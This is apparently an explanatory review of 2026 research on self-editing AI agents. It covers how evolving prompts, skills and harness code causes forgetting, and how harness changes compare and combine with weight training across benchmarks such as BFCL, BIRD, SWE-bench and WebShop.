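The tasks came from BIRD, ScienceWorld and BFCL. In ScienceWorld, the agent does science experiments in a text-based world. In BFCL, it serves a user by calling functions, for example to manage files or book travel. BFCL-Miss requests leave out a necessary detail, which the agent should ask for. BFCL-Base requests include all the necessary details, and unnecessary questions count against the agent.

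| Stream | Blocks, in order | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Topic drift | Three BIRD databases: Formula 1, a coding community, thrombosis | The subject |
| Workflow drift | BFCL-Miss, BFCL-Base | The correct procedure |
| Domain drift | ScienceWorld, BFCL-Base, BIRD (Formula 1) | The whole environment |
| Compound drift | BIRD (coding), BIRD (Formula 1), BFCL-Miss, BFCL-Base | All of these in turn |

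Chen and colleagues compared three methods, all with Gemini 3.6 Flash as the backbone and the same starting harness:

- ReasoningBank adds the most similar note from past attempts to the prompt. It compares notes and new tasks through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
- GEPA rewrites one strategy section, which the agent receives with every task.
- Meta-Harness can edit everything from the instructions to the control code, but keeps an edit only if accuracy rises on validation tasks from the current block.

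### Plasticity, interference and forgetting

After each block, the researchers tested the agent on separate tasks of every type in the stream, with eight attempts at each task. Let A(t, k) be its accuracy on type k after t training tasks, and B_k its accuracy on that type at the start. Let e_k be the end of the block for type k, and T the end of the stream.

Plasticity is what the agent gains on a type during that type's own block:

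P_k = A(e_k, k) − B_k.

Interference is the damage to a type before its block begins. It is the average, over the earlier checkpoints, of

max(0, B_k − A(t, k)).

Forgetting is the loss after the block ends:

F_k = max(0, A(e_k, k) − A(T, k)).

The stream's P, I and F are averages over the types, and its stability is S = −(I + F). A stability of 0 means that learning the other types did not hurt the agent's performance on any type.

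On the workflow stream, GEPA's accuracy on BFCL-Miss rose from 53.8% at the start to 69.3% after that block, then fell to 56.3% by the end, so it gained 15.5 points and later lost 13.0 of them. On BFCL-Base it gained 6.5 points with no interference. The stream's plasticity is therefore (15.5 + 6.5)/2 = 11.0, and its stability is −13.0/2 = −6.5.

These are the averages over all four streams, in percentage points:

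| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

GEPA forgot the most but still had the largest net gain because it had learned much more. The exception was topic drift, where GEPA ended 1.7 points below its starting accuracy and Meta-Harness ended 1.5 points below its own.

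ReasoningBank's true losses may be smaller than those in the table. The formulas count drops but ignore rises, so random variation would give even an unchanged agent a negative stability score. Most measurements use 400 attempts, and at that number random variation could account for up to about 1.7 points. That is too little to explain ReasoningBank's largest single loss, 8 points on BFCL-Miss.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current methods give up stability (keeping old skills) to gain plasticity (learning new ones). The comparison between GEPA and ReasoningBank supports this, but Meta-Harness learned less than ReasoningBank and was no more stable, so learning less does not in itself protect old skills.

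### Learning to ask, then learning not to

GEPA's loss on BFCL-Miss shows how an agent can unlearn a useful habit, in this case asking for missing details. For example, a user might request a flight from Rome to Oslo without giving a date. The starting agent nearly always guessed and called the function, and asked first in only about 4–6% of attempts. During the BFCL-Miss block, GEPA added instructions to ask first, and the rate rose to 29.8% (119 of 400 attempts).

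In the next block, every request was complete. GEPA rewrote the agent's instructions to tell it to act without asking. When the researchers tested the agent again on incomplete requests, it asked in only 45 of 400 attempts (11.2%).

Asking when a detail is missing and otherwise acting would work in both blocks, so the two don't conflict. But the second block contained no incomplete requests, so a rule against asking did no visible harm there. GEPA learned from the tasks it was currently seeing, and nothing in them favored keeping the condition about missing details.

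Meta-Harness made the same mistake on the compound stream. It had written the rule about missing details into its instructions, memory and skills, but the extra copies didn't protect the rule because a later edit replaced all three. The rate of asking about missing details fell from 60.8% to 8.5%.

Rules learned on earlier tasks can also lower accuracy on a new type of task before the agent trains on it. After the two database blocks of the compound stream, GEPA's instructions were to explore the available data and test queries before answering. When a BFCL request was incomplete, the agent tended to call lookup functions instead of asking the user. Its accuracy on BFCL-Miss fell 6.8 points below the starting level before it had trained on any BFCL tasks.

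Some old rules disappear because GEPA condenses them. When the compound stream moved from databases to BFCL, GEPA cut seven sections of database advice (3,386 characters) to one (1,034 characters). Its 4-point gain on the Formula 1 database was gone by the end. On the domain stream, GEPA kept all six ScienceWorld sections word for word, added new ones after them, and forgot nothing. A single prompt can therefore keep earlier lessons, but nothing in the method ensured that GEPA would add text rather than replace it.

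One possible remedy is to mix the task types so that the agent sees each one regularly. Chen and colleagues tried this with the four types from the compound stream. GEPA's net gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, while Meta-Harness's rose from 0.8 to 1.9. With GEPA, rules for the different types still had to share limited space in the prompt.

### When similar requests need opposite procedures

ReasoningBank never overwrites its instructions, and it selects a note separately for each task. This works well when task types look different. On the domain stream, once the agent had notes from a block, it never retrieved a note from the wrong environment for tasks of that type, and it forgot nothing.

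The method fails when similar requests need opposite procedures. "Book a flight from Rome to Oslo" and "Book a flight from Rome to Oslo on 3 May" have nearly the same embedding, because embeddings mostly capture what a request is about. But the agent should ask for the missing date in the first case and book the flight in the second.

For an incomplete request from BFCL-Miss, the closest BFCL-Base match was about as similar as the closest BFCL-Miss match, with average scores of 0.840 and 0.837 on a scale where 1 means identical. At the end of the workflow stream, the agent retrieved a BFCL-Base note for 52% of these requests, and its gain on them fell from 12.5 points to 4.5.

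Requiring a minimum similarity would not separate the two BFCL types, but it could keep tasks from receiving irrelevant notes. ReasoningBank always retrieves something, so before a type's block begins, every task of that type receives a note about another type. Excluding the two BFCL types, the best match within a type averaged at least 0.77, and the best match across types averaged at most 0.64. A threshold of about 0.7 would probably block most of the irrelevant notes, along with any notes on related topics that might have helped.

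Other systems use more than similarity. *LifeMem* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups past attempts by their underlying workflow before extracting skills, and reports less forgetting. This seems better suited to the flight example, if the agent can tell which workflow a new request needs. *MemRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to estimate which memories are useful, without changing the weights. Its agent had previously solved 4.1% of the tasks it failed, compared with 5.1% for an older memory method. Without filtering, MemRL's figure rose to 7.3%.

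### What Meta-Harness's gate protects

Meta-Harness tests each edit before accepting it, which made the agent much more stable on two of the streams. When Chen and colleagues removed this validation gate and always accepted the best candidate, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 on topic drift and from −0.5 to −5.5 on workflow drift.

The gate achieved this mainly by blocking change. It rejected at least half of the proposed edits on those streams, so the harness stayed the same for much of the later blocks. Meta-Harness's plasticity on workflow drift was 3.8, against 11.0 for GEPA. The gate also approved some bad edits. After the Formula 1 block of the topic stream, accuracy on new Formula 1 questions was 4.5 points lower than at the start, even though each accepted edit had raised the validation score.

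The gate has a more basic weakness because its validation tasks all come from the current block. The edit that removed the rule about missing details passed because none of those tasks needed the rule. Even with the gate, overall stability on the compound stream was −4.4, the worst of the three methods.

A better gate would also test each edit on earlier types of task. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a system that evaluates proposed changes for both new and old abilities before committing them. Even such a gate can't detect damage to types of task the agent hasn't encountered.

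### A coding agent that could no longer fix bugs

The losses can be far larger when an agent edits its control code, or harness. In *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?*, Zhao, Zhang and Li (2026) evolved the harness of mini-SWE-agent on one kind of programming task, then on another. The tasks were fixing bugs from SWE-bench Verified, writing tests from SWT-Bench and adding features from FeatureBench. The weights of the backbone model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, stayed frozen.

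Meta-Harness reached 94% on bug fixing, but its score on the same bugs fell to 32% after five more rounds of evolution on adding features. When the five rounds were on writing tests instead, it lost 98% of its bug-fixing performance, and a second method, AHE, lost all of its own.

The cause of the near-total loss was simple. In SWT-Bench, the agent should submit only tests, so evolution added a check that rejected any submission that changed other files. Nobody can fix a bug in a library under that rule. Zhao and colleagues confirmed the explanation by adding individual changes to the best bug-fixing harness:

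| Change added | Bugs fixed | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 246 seconds |
| Check that allows only test files | 0% | 416 seconds |
| Workflow for adding features | 66% | 822 seconds |
| Time and step reminders | 96% | 440 seconds |

Deleting one check would probably restore most of the performance, so this score of zero is very different from damage spread across a model's weights. *SEAGym*, which reruns the same 80 training tasks on every saved harness, similarly does not count the losses of one faulty intermediate version as ordinary forgetting.

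The drop to 66% is harder to interpret because the workflow for adding features blocked network commands such as pip and git, which the agent had been using while fixing bugs. The fixes to these bugs are public, so the agent may have lost some of the 30 points because it could no longer look them up, rather than because it had lost a skill.

In one preliminary run, Meta-Harness kept both abilities by writing a condition that required tests for test-writing tasks and source code for everything else. The condition recognised test-writing tasks by a fixed phrase that appeared in every SWT-Bench prompt. When Zhao and colleagues varied the wording, Meta-Harness no longer produced such conditions. Separate rules for each type of task work only if the agent can recognise the type, and real users would rarely repeat the phrase this condition relied on.

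### When the harness grows from outside

An agent can get worse at old tasks even if nobody changes or deletes anything already in its harness. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when developers keep adding tools, skills or specialists (helper agents that each handle one kind of data, such as emails or files). The benchmark has 17 streams and 802 tasks, with 520 tools, 42 skills and 62 specialists.

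Each stream begins with the items that the most tasks need and adds items that fewer tasks need in three to six stages. A task enters the stream as soon as all the items it needs are available. At every later stage, a fresh agent attempts the old tasks with the larger harness. The agent has no notes or edits from earlier stages, so any decline in performance must come from the additions or from chance.

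Performance on old tasks dropped by 12.1% as agents accumulated tools, 13.8% as they accumulated skills and 46.4% as they accumulated specialists. The project page for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* reports a smaller worst-case loss of 34.7%, also for specialists, based on how performance on earlier groups of tasks changes over a stream of tasks.

Each kind of addition causes a different difficulty. With more tools, the agent has more possible actions to choose from. With more skills, it has to find the right one in a larger collection and then use it. Specialists cause the most trouble because the lead agent has no tools of its own in these tests, and each new specialist makes it harder to choose the right one. To look up a customer and send an email, for example, the lead agent must choose two specialists, explain the job to each and pass the result from one to the other.

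Ke and colleagues call this harness-induced forgetting, although the agent has not lost any knowledge. The result matters for agents that save their own tools and skills, because a library can make an agent perform worse even if every item in it is correct. When the researchers let agents learn from experience as the harness grew, the gains were inconsistent, and the methods that best preserved old abilities often left agents less able to use new ones.

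*ContinualSkillBench* raises the question of whether agents need saved skills. It has five domains, each with 100 related subtasks that get harder and let agents reuse earlier work. Agents generally did better when they worked through the subtasks in order. But on average, keeping earlier attempts and feedback in the prompt worked about as well as maintaining a skill library. Saved skills helped most with repeated procedures and exact output formats. Weaker models tended to build larger libraries of narrow skills, which could make later choices harder.

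### Skills that fit their practice tasks too closely

A skill can also fail on new tasks of the type it was made for. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this skill overfitting in *SkillBoost*. Repeated edits improve results on the tasks the agent has practised, but much of the improvement disappears on new ones. This happens because each edit is based on a few failures but applies to every later task.

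In *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, Piao, Wang and Chen (2026) describe a skill for analysing biomedical data that told the agent to create a summary file when the task required one. After some failures, an edit changed the instruction to always create one. Success rose by 5 points on the training tasks but fell by 5 points on new tasks.

The study tested six methods on six benchmarks and measured each skill's gain over an agent with no skill. Of the 36 skills, 21 improved results on the training tasks. Five of those kept the whole gain on new tasks, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. The comparison with an agent with no skill allows for the possibility that the new tasks are harder.

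The remedy that Lin and colleagues propose, SkillBoost, has three stages:

1. A model traces groups of similar failures to the part of the skill responsible, such as a step in the workflow or a constraint.
2. It writes several alternative repairs, normally four. Some correct only the observed error, while others try to cover similar cases that have not yet occurred.
3. The system reruns the most promising candidates on the full set of practice tasks. It accepts a repair only if it fixes more tasks than it breaks and the share it breaks stays below a limit.

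One proposed edit lengthened a rule from 87 lines to 150. The system rejected it because it fixed 20 spreadsheet tasks but broke 23 others. Retesting only the tasks that had failed earlier would have shown the 20 fixes and missed the 23 new failures. When the system did not rerun all the tasks to check edits, final accuracy on new spreadsheet tasks fell from 82.5% to 75.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 and from 80.0% to 67.5% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

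Across 20 combinations of model and benchmark, skills from an earlier method, SkillOpt, scored an average of 7.8 points lower on new tasks than on practice tasks. For SkillBoost, the average difference was only 0.1 points. The rerun can't fully explain this smaller difference, because it uses the same practice tasks that prompted the edits. It can reveal a repair that damages other practice tasks, but not a rule that works only on the practice tasks. Broader repairs may help avoid such rules.

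Piao and colleagues go further and suggest not saving task skills at all. Their system, GSO, keeps only a general guide on how to write skills. For each task it writes a new skill from the guide and the task's own files, then discards it, so a column name from one spreadsheet can't become a rule for the next. GSO beat the best existing method on all six benchmarks, by 4.3 to 22.5 points. It also checked its output and could retry once, which the other methods could not, so some of the lead may come from the second attempt.

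### Would training the weights forget less?

These experiments show that agents can forget even when their weights are frozen. They don't show whether changing the harness causes more or less forgetting than training the weights, because Chen, Zhao, Ke and their colleagues did not train weights on their streams. Mao and colleagues measured forgetting after weight training, but they used other tasks and a different model, so the numbers are not comparable.

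*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. It tested GEPA and several kinds of weight training on the same sequences of tasks, using the small model Qwen3-8B. In one sequence, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved the financial score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage, the most severe forgetting of any method. Only SDFT finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. SDFT is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the model's outputs close to those of its previous version.

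The ranking was different when the task was to learn facts that had recently changed on Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 to 1, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, while GEPA's fell from 0.32 to 0.26. GEPA also learned the new facts best. GRPO learned less than GEPA but did not lose old facts as it gained new ones. Neither changing the prompt nor changing the weights is always safer, at least for a small model and tasks that mostly need a single answer.

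Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran a similar comparison with agents that fix bugs, use apps and query databases. On average, keeping past attempts in the prompt raised success from 28.8% to as much as 49.4%, while training the weights with GRPO raised it to 37.0%. But the researchers scored each task before the agent learned from it and never retested earlier tasks, so these figures measure learning but not forgetting. A direct test could add weight training to the streams that Chen and colleagues built. This would require replacing Gemini with an open-weight model and rerunning the harness methods on it.

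## Whether the approaches work better together

Developers can combine the approaches in three ways. They can evolve a harness before deployment and let the agent keep adapting it during use. They can both train the model's weights and evolve its harness. Or they can train the model to make better changes to its own harness.

Suppose one method alone raises an agent's score by 10 points and another raises it by 6. If the two together raise it by 16, the gains add. If they raise it by 12, the gains overlap. If they raise it by only 8, less than the better method alone, the methods conflict. To tell these cases apart, researchers need the agent's score with neither method, with each one alone, and with both.

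### Evolving first and adapting later

An agent evolved by the Mendel Gödel Machine could also write its own tools during each task, as Live-SWE-agent does. Liu and colleagues tested their evolved agents only in fixed form, so nobody knows whether the gains from the two methods would add up. In TTHE, an evolved database harness answered three more of the 20 new questions when it kept adapting, which hints that they might. But the test did not include an agent that adapted to the new questions without first being evolved, so it lacks one of the four scores needed to check.

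All four are available for written skills. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillComposer*, trained a small model to create a skill from an attempt at a task, to merge two similar skills into a more general one, and to improve a skill after a further attempt. They used it in three modes:

- Offline, the model builds a library before deployment. It creates one skill per practice task and merges those that are similar. The agent later loads the most suitable skill, or none.
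- Online, there is no library. The agent attempts a task, the model writes a skill from that attempt, and the agent retries the task several times while the model improves the skill.
- In hybrid mode, the agent starts with a skill from the library, and the model improves it over several attempts.

The agents ran on models with 4 or 27 billion parameters. The table gives their scores in percent on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems.

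| Mode | τ²-bench, 4B | τ²-bench, 27B | LiveCodeBench, 4B | LiveCodeBench, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 79.5 | 83.5 | 56.6 | 79.7 |
| Offline | 81.0 | 83.3 | 54.7 | 78.0 |
| Online | 84.8 | 88.0 | 59.1 | 83.1 |
| Hybrid | 85.7 | 87.0 | 59.0 | 82.9 |

Hybrid mode scored highest in only one of the four comparisons, by 0.9 points. Online mode scored highest in the other three by 1.0 points or less, which is too little to show that the two approaches conflict. Almost all of the benefit came from adapting at runtime.

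The library's value seems to depend on where its practice tasks came from. On τ²-bench, where they came from the benchmark's own training set, the library alone helped the smaller agent slightly. On LiveCodeBench, where they were 500 random problems from another collection, the library alone made both agents worse. The smaller agent did better in hybrid mode than in online mode on the hardest programming problems (31.3% solved, compared with 29.3%), but worse on medium ones (69.2%, compared with 72.7%). Zhang, Feng and colleagues suggest that a skill can mislead an agent on problems it could solve without help.

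The scores also overstate how well the two modes that adapt at runtime would perform in practice. Both retry each task, which a real customer-service agent can't do after it has cancelled someone's order. The reported figure comes from whichever round had the best average.

### An evolved program that adapted less well

Preparation can also be a hindrance. *JET* (Teng, Cai and An, 2026) compared two starting programs on WebShop, the simulated online shop. The "warm" program had already evolved on 500 clothing purchases, with access to the true reward for each. The "cold" program was the original version. Each then evolved for 40 rounds on 500 purchases of garden, beauty, electronics and grocery products.

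In this second stage, neither program had access to the true rewards, so a judge estimated them. The judge was also a program, which Teng and colleagues had evolved to predict the rewards of clothing purchases and then frozen. WebShop gives partial credit, so a rug of the right kind, colour and price but the wrong size earned 0.83 out of 1. The evolved judge predicted that score almost exactly, while a judge with a fixed marking scheme gave the same purchase only 0.32.

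These are the average rewards over five runs:

| Program | Tasks used for adaptation | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage (cold program) | 0.315 | not reported |
| Evolved on clothing only | 0.626 | 0.639 |
| Adapted to the new products only | 0.780 | 0.792 |
| Both stages | 0.695 | 0.695 |

The clothing program started with twice the reward of the cold program, which had only adapted to the new products, but it finished with a lower reward. On unseen tasks, the clothing program, which had gone through both stages, made exactly the right purchase 34.2% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the cold program. This result meets the definition of a conflict given above.

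Teng and colleagues think that evolving programs on clothing biased later edits towards habits that suit clothing. For example, a program built around choosing garment sizes might go on treating size as the main decision when the customer wants shampoo. They did not test this explanation directly, but they recorded that the judge ended up choosing the best program the search had produced in every run. Poor selection therefore does not explain the result; the warm searches produced weaker candidates on average.

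The size of the conflict is much less certain, because the large advantage for cold starts on WebShop comes from one series of runs. In another series with the same tasks and search settings, cold starts averaged only 0.687 on unseen tasks, slightly below the warm result in the table. In a third comparison, where programs also had to maintain their initial performance on clothing, cold starts reached 0.710 on the adaptation tasks and warm starts reached 0.703.

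A second environment, PushT, shows the same pattern. A program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, and the judge can calculate the true score from the block's position. Programs prepared on easier versions of the task covered 67% of the target after adaptation, and unprepared programs covered 77%.

Preparing the agent on different tasks thus improved its initial performance but not its final performance, which may have been worse. Such preparation could still be worthwhile for an agent that must perform well immediately. A developer who expects a long period of adaptation could also keep the unevolved program and let the search start from either version.

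### Training the weights and evolving the harness

Chen (2026), in *Beyond Weight Updates*, tested a coding assistant called Codev, running on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, in all four combinations of original or trained weights and the original or evolved harness. Chen trained the weights with SAO, a reinforcement learning method that learns from one attempt per task rather than comparing a group of attempts as GRPO does. For the harness, Chen extended GEPA to edit tool descriptions, skills and examples as well as prompts. This produced a separate set of harness changes, called an adapter, for each type of work.

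| Version | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | OfficeBench (150 tasks) | Terminal-Bench (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31% | 28% | 35% |
| Trained weights | 52% | 49% | 55% |
| Evolved harness | 48% | 51% | 46% |
| Both | 61% | 63% | 64% |

Together, the two changes gained 30, 35 and 29 points, less than the sums of their separate gains, which were 38, 44 and 31. Chen attributes the shortfall to the two methods partly fixing the same failures.

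Some shortfall is unavoidable, though, because an agent can stop failing a task only once. Suppose that training removes a certain share of the original failures, and that a better harness removes the same share of failures whether or not the weights have changed. The failure rate with both is then

F(both) = F(weights) × F(harness) / F(original).

On SWE-bench this gives 0.48 × 0.52 / 0.69 = 0.36, or a predicted score of 64%. The predictions for OfficeBench and Terminal-Bench are 65% and 63%. All three actual scores were within three points of these predictions, so the methods combined much as two unrelated improvements would.

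Training took about 800 hours of H100 time over two days, or roughly $2,400 at $3 an hour, while evolving a harness took about four hours and no GPU training. Evolution gained 17 points on SWE-bench compared with 21 for training, beat training on OfficeBench, and achieved about half of training's gain on Terminal-Bench. The comparison slightly understates the cost of evolution because the GPU total leaves out running the model on candidate harnesses.

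These results come from one training run per version. The paper also does not clearly separate the tasks that guided evolution from those that produced the final scores. If they were the same, the evolved harness's scores are probably too high. Still, the combined agent beat the better single method by 9 to 12 points, a fairly large lead for samples of this size.

Chen also argues that weight training can damage general reasoning, and that changing the harness avoids this. After fine-tuning, a model reached its length limit before finishing its reasoning in 13.2% of cases, up from 8.8%. The median length of its reasoning fell from 4,600 characters to 1,951. But this was a different model, with 4 billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the figures don't show what happened to the reasoning of the agent in the table. Shorter reasoning can also be an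 improvement if the answers stay correct.

There is better evidence that the harness adapters did little harm on other benchmarks, since each one changed the scores on the other two by only one point. Chen did not report the same test for the trained weights.

### Whether training makes the harness redundant

A model trained on trajectories collected under a harness may no longer need that harness. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* on DeepPlanning, in which an agent plans multi-day trips by looking up flights, hotels and attractions. They first evolved a harness on 48 tasks, then trained a weight adapter like LifeSkill's to imitate the model's best trajectories under that harness. Finally, they ran the original and trained models on 72 unseen tasks, each with the old harness and with the new one. The table shows scores out of 1, using the better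 of two adapters for each model.

| Version | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.164 | 0.323 |
| Evolved harness | 0.297 | 0.442 |
| Trained weights | 0.290 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.379 | 0.449 |

With the smaller model, the combined gain was close to the sum of the two separate gains. Training the larger model under the evolved harness put the whole benefit into its weights, so using that harness afterward added nothing. Differences below 0.035 are within the noise, so the last three scores for the 9B model are effectively the same.

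Tian and colleagues attribute the results to how each model failed. The 4B model often got stuck in loops or ran out of steps. With the evolved harness, it delivered a plan on 90% of unseen tasks, up from 55%. The 9B model already delivered a plan almost every time, but many of its plans were poor. Training reduced the share of attempts that failed because of a poor plan from about a quarter to about one in twenty.

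An adapter trained on trajectories with shuffled answers made both models worse than they had been without training, so the benefit came from the content of the trajectories rather than practice with their format.

Some gains from the harness can't be trained into the weights. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, evolving the harness added 0.09 by showing the model two pages of its history instead of one. Training on the resulting trajectories did not add to this gain. Training can teach a model to avoid loops, but it can't supply a page that the harness leaves out. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend using training for changes that affect what the model writes and the harness for changes that affect what it sees.

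Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights*, built a customer-service agent on Gemma 4 12B. After a batch of conversations, the base model diagnosed the failures and wrote rules into the agent's skills. GRPO then trained the weights with those rules in the prompt. Two rounds raised the success rate on τ²-bench by 12.5 points on retail tasks and 19.5 points on airline tasks.

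The rules supplied knowledge the agent lacked, while training made it apply what it knew more consistently. On airline tasks that the original agent never solved, the agent succeeded 27% of the time with the rules alone and 5% with the trained weights alone. On tasks that the original agent always solved, it succeeded 95–99% of the time with the trained weights and 87–93% with the rules.

Consistency matters for an agent that handles the same request every day. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 41% chance of getting four requests right in a row, while one that succeeds 95% of the time has an 81% chance. The rate at which the final agent succeeded in all four attempts rose by 18.4 points for the shop and 22.0 for the airline.

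When the researchers removed the rules, the trained weights alone barely improved the calculation of airline fees and prices, probably because a model that can read a fee during training gains nothing by memorising it. LifeSkill instead removed each skill from the prompt before training.

A written skill is therefore most likely to become redundant when it describes a general habit that the model practises during training. Even then, the file may be worth keeping, because a new backbone model will not have had that training.

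### The order of updates

Changing the harness first can make training more productive. GRPO learns nothing from a task if every attempt at it succeeds or every attempt fails. With G attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of a useful mixture is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is about 15% when the agent succeeds 2% of the time and 83% when it succeeds 20% of the time. A new rule that makes a nearly impossible task occasionally solvable therefore gives training many more successes to learn from, so Zhang, Ren and colleagues update the rules before the weights in each round. They also made up to 16 attempts at the hardest tasks. Of 112 tasks that the agent had failed four times out of four, it then solved 70 at least once.

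The model's weights and its harness may also stop working well together. A reminder in the harness that helped the model before training may distract it afterward. *JoMoHa* (2026) warns that alternating between weight and harness updates is not enough to keep them compatible, and proposes training the model that writes the harness together with the one that solves the tasks. *VACE* (2026) still alternates, but tests each proposed harness with the newly trained model before the next round of training.

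In Chen's experiment, the agent with both changes appears to have combined weights and harness changes that Chen had developed separately, which suggests that the two are not always incompatible. The risk of incompatibility should be greater when both the weights and the harness go through many rounds of changes.

### Training an agent to reconfigure itself

Runtime adaptation usually relies on whatever ability the model already has to judge what needs changing. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSelf*, instead made changing the configuration one of the agent's ordinary actions and trained the model to use it. The agent works in stages. For each stage it has a sub-goal, a strategy, a set of tools, some notes and a method of managing its record. When this configuration no longer suits the task, the agent changes it in four steps:

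1. It summarises the current stage and calls a reconfiguration tool, explaining what should change.
2. The tool returns the summaries of all stages so far and a list of every available tool.
3. The same model writes the next configuration.
4. The agent starts the next stage with an empty record, relying on the notes it has carried over.

The agent chooses among existing tools, whereas Live-SWE-agent writes new ones.

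In training, the model first imitated successful trajectories from a much larger model. It then attempted tasks itself and learned from its successes and failures through KTO, which needs only a pass or fail label for each attempt. Every decision in an attempt received the same label because it is hard to tell which reconfiguration determined the outcome.

The table shows the average accuracy with Qwen3-8B on four sets of research and general assistant tasks.

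| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed configuration | 16.5% |
| Reconfiguration, no training | 35.3% |
| After imitation | 39.1% |
| After KTO | 45.3% |

The full gain is 28.8 points, but 18.8 of them came before any training. Some of those 18.8 points may be due to extra computation, since on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks, the untrained reconfiguring agent used about 30,300 tokens per task and the fixed agent used about 9,500.

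Most of the benefit on GAIA seems to come from dividing the work into sub-goals and passing notes between stages. Accuracy fell from 35.2% to 27.3% without the notes and to 30.9% without the sub-goals. Of the 165 tasks, the agent solved only one fewer without the choice of strategy and three fewer without the choice of tools.

Having the agent write its own configurations also helped. When Zhou, Wang and colleagues had a separate copy of the same model write them, using the summaries but not the agent's full record, average accuracy across five sets of tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.9%. A summary evidently leaves out details that matter for the next stage.

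The other 10 points came from training, but they may not all reflect better reconfiguration. Training also taught the model to carry out tasks, and the fixed agent did not receive the same training. After training, the agent solved more GAIA tasks with fewer reconfigurations, 5.7 per task instead of 6.3. Better configuration decisions could explain this, but so could better execution within each stage.

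### Rewarding edits that help later tasks

*Learning to Self-Evolve* avoids this ambiguity by training only the model that edits the instructions. The model that performs the tasks keeps its original weights, so any improvement must come from the text it receives.

The aim is to maximise total accuracy over a series of edits. Training on the whole series would be expensive, and it would be hard to tell which edit had helped. Chen, Xu and colleagues therefore train on one edit at a time, with the reward

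r = R(c₁) − R(c₀),

where R is the accuracy on a fixed set of other problems, c₀ is the current set of instructions and c₁ is the edited set. The editor has no influence over R(c₀), so subtracting it does not change the average direction of the updates. It does remove much of the noise that arises because some databases are easier than others. This reward led to 67.3% accuracy on BIRD, the database benchmark, compared with 63.0% when GRPO rewarded the final accuracy.

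In use, the editor makes many edits in a row, so it must also be able to improve its own earlier work. Chen, Xu and colleagues trained it for this by starting each training step from one of about 4,000 sets of instructions collected at different points in earlier runs.

At test time, the system keeps every version in a tree. In each of 25 rounds, it picks a version with high accuracy or few previous edits, tries it on ten problems and gives the results to the editor. Without the tree, accuracy on one database fell from 56% to below 30% after a few bad edits and never recovered.

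In the table, the same 4-billion-parameter model performs all the tasks, and only the editor differs. MMLU-Redux consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

| Editor | BIRD | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|
| None (original instructions) | 57.2% | 67.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 62.2% | 71.2% |
| GEPA with Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.2% | 72.5% |
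| Qwen3-4B, trained | 67.3% | 73.3% |

Training doubled the small editor's gain on BIRD, from 5.0 to 10.1 points. It helped less on MMLU-Redux, probably because knowledge of one database applies to every question about it, while one question on law or anatomy reveals little about the next.

All the gains over the original instructions are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best of the 25 rounds, measured on the same 50 problems per subject that guided the search. This should affect the ranking of editors less, since all had the same number of rounds. The method also needs the correct answers to the problems it learns from, which many deployed agents won't have.

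Chen, Xu and colleagues also tried the trained editor on a model already trained with reinforcement learning on database queries. Editing its instructions raised its accuracy from 57.7% to 64.4%. They conclude that weight training and instruction editing are complementary. But the gain of 6.7 points was smaller than the general model's 10.1, which may mean that the benefits of the two methods partly overlap, or that the editor suits the general model better because it was trained with that model.

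Other systems train the model that edits the harness, but for different parts of it. *Evo²* (2026) trains a model to rewrite the harness's code while the model that performs the tasks stays fixed. In SkillComposer, training the model that writes skills raised scores in online mode by about two points.

The largest effect of this kind comes from web agents that explore a site before receiving a task. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, trained models to visit a website and write notes for later use. The reward during training was how much the notes raised the success rate on questions about the site. After training, the agent explores new sites without a reward.

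Writing notes did not help Qwen3-30B until it had learned how to do it. On WebWalker, a benchmark of questions about websites, the model answered 22.0% correctly without notes and 19.5% with notes it wrote before training. After training, it answered 40.9% correctly with its own notes.

The training had also changed the model that answered the questions, so the notes may not be the only reason for the 40.9%. But notes from another trained model also helped models that had received none of this training, raising accuracy by 18.3 points for Qwen3-14B and 21.0 points for Kimi-K2-Turbo. Much of the benefit must therefore come from the text of the notes.

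Exploring a website is worthwhile only if the agent then does several tasks on it. The trajectories that the model first learned from averaged 375 steps per website, and having notes saved about four steps per question. If the trained agent explores for as long, it must answer roughly 90 questions to save as many steps as it used exploring, although the higher success rate could make exploration worthwhile after far fewer.

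Here training gives the model's weights a general skill, which is knowing how to explore a site and what to record. The model could not have learned the facts in its notes before seeing the specific site, so training makes the notes more useful instead of redundant.

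## What safety testing can cover when agents edit themselves

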